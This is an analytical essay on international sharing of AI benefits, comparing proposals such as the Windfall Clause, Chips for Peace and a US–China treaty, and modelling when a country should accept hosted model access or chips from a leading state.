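*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three kinds of things a leading state or company can share: the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and trained people; access to finished systems; and the money that AI earns. Sharing resources does the most for self-reliance. Access is the easiest to provide because companies already want customers. Money is the most flexible, but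 recipients do not learn to build models by receiving it.

The best-known plan for sharing money is the Windfall Clause of 2019, under which AI companies would pledge, before they were rich, to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI began with a similar plan that capped investors' returns and sent any excess to a charity, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to drop the cap to attract investors. Governments could instead tax AI profits and raise their foreign aid, but the precedent is poor. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

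Other plans attach conditions to sharing. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposes a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI at home and agree not to spread its most dangerous abilities. Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* explains that the shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would promote access and check safeguards. Under a companion treaty, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import advanced chips.

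Industry has taken up the idea. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive proposed a forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". The Express Tribune (2026) reported that OpenAI had already backed a body with China as a member. Such a body might take a long time to become useful. LawAI's *International AI Institutions* notes that the IAEA took four years to adopt its first safeguards document and forty to get stronger inspection powers.

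The most demanding plan is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, while people could keep using today's safe applications.

| Proposal | What members would get | What they would give | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | Computing power, data, training | Usually little | Self-reliance |
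| Shared access | Use of finished systems | Rules on use | Development, or allies |
| Windfall Clause or higher aid | Money | Nothing | Development |
| Chips for Peace | Benefits from the coalition | Regulation; no spread of dangerous abilities | Safety, slower spread |
| AI agency and chip treaty | Advanced chips, help with research | Certified rules, inspection | Safety, slower spread |
| US–China treaty | Continued use of safe applications | A halt to work on superintelligence | Ending the race |

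In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) combine redistribution and technology transfer with a ban on spreading dangerous abilities. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue instead that everyone is morally entitled to benefit from advanced technology, partly because inventors everywhere draw on knowledge humanity built up together. If they are right, a poor country should get its share whether or not it gives anything up, and a leading state could not fairly use that share as leverage.

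### Where AI differs from the older technologies

**Hosted access can end at once.** A reactor keeps running for a while on the fuel already inside it, so a customer whose supplier stops deliveries has time to find another. A company can switch off a hosted model the same day, as Anthropic did in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. This makes a promise of access less believable than a promise of fuel. It also makes the promise much easier for the leading state to offer, so recipients will probably get many of them.

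Nobody can recall released weights, so a promise to publish a model can't be reversed once the developer has published it. Before then, the promise is among the hardest to believe, because shared know-how can't be taken back either, and leading states kept only two of their eight tested promises to share it. Published models are also less capable than the best closed ones. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, the Chinese open model, on a simulated attack on a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap.

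Because companies hold the technology, either the government or a company can break a government's promise of access to AI. Directors also owe duties to shareholders, which makes large gifts legally awkward. But a company that earns money from foreign customers will lobby to keep serving them, as Nvidia did over its chips for China. Commercial access is therefore more credible than a government's promise of charity.

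Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers. This concentration makes inspection easier because there are fewer firms to watch, but it also leaves a recipient with fewer alternatives if a supplier or its government changes its mind.

**Markets may spread AI without any promises from leading states.** People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama models, and the price of using a given model has fallen quickly. A leading state can easily keep a promise to provide what people could already buy, but recipients won't agree to restraint in return. Markets also leave many people out. About a third of the world has no reliable internet connection, and Dennis and colleagues calculated in 2025 that a month's moderate use of a leading model would cost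 about 17 per cent of average monthly income in Ethiopia. They also warn that a leading state could restrict trade that would otherwise have happened, then offer to lift the restriction as a "benefit".

**A lead may matter more in AI than in earlier technologies, and it may be short.** The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. China is therefore close enough that it should demand near-certainty before standing down. Justen argues that a lead can also do harm before it grows. If rivals believe the leader could one day break any promise with few consequences, they might refuse deals that would have been good for them, even if that belief is false.

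**AI lacks an obvious threshold like weapons-grade uranium.** An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Hatz, in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, observes that AI has no obvious equivalent and that nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced system is safe. A leading state can therefore keep changing what it will share and give a plausible security reason each time. This seems as serious a problem as the off switch, since late conditions and security fears did much to undermine sharing in the older cases.

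### Devices that could make a promise hold

The simplest remedy is for the leader to deliver the promised benefits before the recipient restrains its own program. The Baruch Plan and the 1994 deal with North Korea both asked the weaker side to move first, and both failed. But China kept the enrichment equipment that the Soviet Union had delivered before the two countries fell out. Early delivery is safest with benefits that run out, such as money or a year of hosted access, and riskiest with know-how and chips.

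**Contracts signed in advance** have a mixed record. They protected utilities when the United States closed its enrichment order book in 1974, but not COVAX when India held back vaccine exports. A contract with an AI company would not protect the recipient either if the company's government banned the export. The recipient therefore also needs that government's signed permission for a fixed period. The advance consent to reprocessing that Japan won in 1988 came close to this. The access guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend would need the same permission to survive another order like the one of June 2026.

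A leader could also **leave assets with a third party**. A neutral host could hold a model's weights for countries that lose access to it, much as the bank in Kazakhstan holds reactor fuel. But no country has yet used the fuel bank, and a stored model would not last as well as uranium, which keeps for decades. The model would be out of date within a year or so unless the company kept replacing it, so countries would still depend on the company. Shares in AI companies are better suited to being held by a third party, because they would grow in value if AI did. Dennis and colleagues describe an "AI Growth Bond", under which a public body would buy stakes in AI companies and pay the dividends to other countries.

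Having several suppliers helped India's Tarapur plant more than its contract with the United States did, but each supplier helped only while it disagreed with Washington about the conditions. AI suppliers also disagree. Chinese laboratories are now the global default for open-weight models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that severe restrictions would push demand towards providers outside Western rules. A leading state can remove the protection of having several suppliers by demanding exclusivity, as Washington in effect did when the Emirati company G42 gave up its Huawei equipment. Countries that want this protection should refuse such terms or demand a lot in return.

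A law is harder to reverse than a president's promise. The GPS law of 1997 has outlasted several presidents, but Congress also passed the Acts that cut off Britain and changed India's terms. The most useful precedent is the exemption that Congress gave existing nuclear partners in its defence law for 2020. An AI law could include a similar exemption from the start, although a later Congress could repeal it.

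**Small matched steps** suit rivals best. The 1987 missile treaty worked because each side destroyed weapons that the other could count. The steps in the North Korean deal did not match, because the freeze came at once and the reactors were due nine years later. AI rivals would first need something they could count. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verification methods and shared safety protocols are among the safest subjects for joint work. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check nuclear tests, and which helped later arms control agreements. Patell and Guest list technical problems that researchers must still solve before countries can show one another what their AI systems will and won't do. Until then, the steps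 would have to involve things outsiders can already see, such as chips and data centres.

### Two offers compared

The break-even formula can compare an offer of hosted access with an offer of computing power in the recipient's country. The break-even reliability is the sum of the value of racing and the loss from a broken promise, divided by the sum of the value of a kept promise and the same loss.

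Suppose a country's own AI programme is worth 20, as in the earlier example. Hosted access is worth 50 to it, because it gets the best models without paying for data centres. If the leader cuts off access, the country loses 20, because it has closed its laboratories and built public services on the model. The chips are worth 40, since the country has to supply the power and engineers and run less capable models. If the leader stops sending chips, those already installed keep working, and the country still gains 10.

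Hosted access is then worth accepting only if the probability that the leader keeps its promise is at least (20 + 20) / (50 + 20) = 0.57. The threshold for the chips is (20 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 0.33, because the country still gains 10 if the leader breaks its promise. The country should therefore accept chips from a much less trustworthy leader, although it would prefer hosted access if it could be sure that either promise would be kept.

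| Assumption changed | Hosted access | Chips at home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Hosted access is worth 80, not 50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| The country keeps its laboratories open, so a cut-off costs nothing | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| The leader can disable the chips, so a cut-off costs 20 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Racing is worth 30, not 20 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Chips rank ahead of a hosted model because of what the country has left after a broken promise. Even a far better hosted model would not reverse the ranking, since its threshold would fall to that of the chips only if it were worth 100, as much as winning the race outright. An off switch in the chips would reverse the ranking by itself. Without a switch, the ranking still reverses if the chip buyer loses more than about 7 from a broken promise, which could happen if spare parts or software updates stopped.

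A later phase of Belfield's chip treaty would add control features to the chips. If a foreign government could use these to stop the chips, or if buyers merely suspected that it could, the chips would lose the advantage that made them worth accepting from an unreliable supplier. A feature that only reports a chip's location would do less harm, provided buyers believe it does nothing else.

The example leaves out the leader's side. Leading states fully kept 37 per cent of their tested promises. If the leader were that likely to keep either promise, the country should take the chips and refuse the hosted access. But the chances probably differ, because the leader gives up less by providing hosted access. If they are 0.6 for hosted access and 0.4 for chips, each offer is worth 22 to the country, barely more than racing. The chips would also help the country to race if it changed its mind, which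 is the main reason the leader might never send them.

### Would sharing speed up rivals?

Critics of sharing worry that it would put more competitors at the frontier. Dennis and colleagues accept that having more developers could increase the pressure to skip safety tests, and that sharing technology could lead a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Even safety research can help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues point to training models on human feedback, a safety technique that also made the models perform better.

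Supporters reply that a leader can choose what it shares. Justen suggests sharing models built for one purpose, such as health care, or general models that are one to three generations old. Under this proposal, the leader could monitor, slow down or withdraw access. The United States already gives China data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions, which makes both countries safer without making either much stronger.

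Sharing older models works well for a country far behind the frontier, because they are worth a lot to it and add little danger. It works badly for China, which is seven months behind and can already match most models that Washington would consider old enough to share. A close rival probably already has anything harmless enough to give it, so the offer will not persuade it to stop. Cybersecurity may be an exception. In the July 2026 tests, K3 failed to run its own code through any of 41 flaws in a browser component, while the most capable closed models succeeded with about 20 on average. Help in finding and repairing such flaws would be worth something even to Beijing, but Washington restricted its own allies' access to this ability that summer.

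### Would sharing create dependence?

The other main objection is that sharing can harm recipients. A country that plans its hospitals or schools around a shared model is worse off after a cut-off than if it had never had the model. Even if the supply continues, the terms can hold a country back. Dennis and colleagues mention bans on developing competing models and requirements to use one company's cloud. They add that technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, often came with intellectual property terms that kept recipients from adapting what they received. Wiaterek and Snoeij see a similar pattern in global health and space, where benefit-sharing has rarely reduced the imbalance of power.

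But refusing the offer does not make a country independent. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the leading models grows by two to three and a half times each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind such systems. Very few states could keep up. They recommend a more modest independence, in which a country runs models on its own machines, keeps open models in reserve, pools computing power with its neighbours and trains its own people. They also think the danger is some way off, because most successful cyberattacks exploit ordinary failings that a country can fix without a frontier model.

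A country that chooses its share carefully can therefore become less dependent, but only if leading states offer the right kind. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that neither training programmes nor national strategies can replace missing chips. The recipients' priorities also differ from those of the people writing most of the proposals. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over the six months before one AI summit session in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Only governments ranked building countries' own abilities first, while most other groups put safety first.
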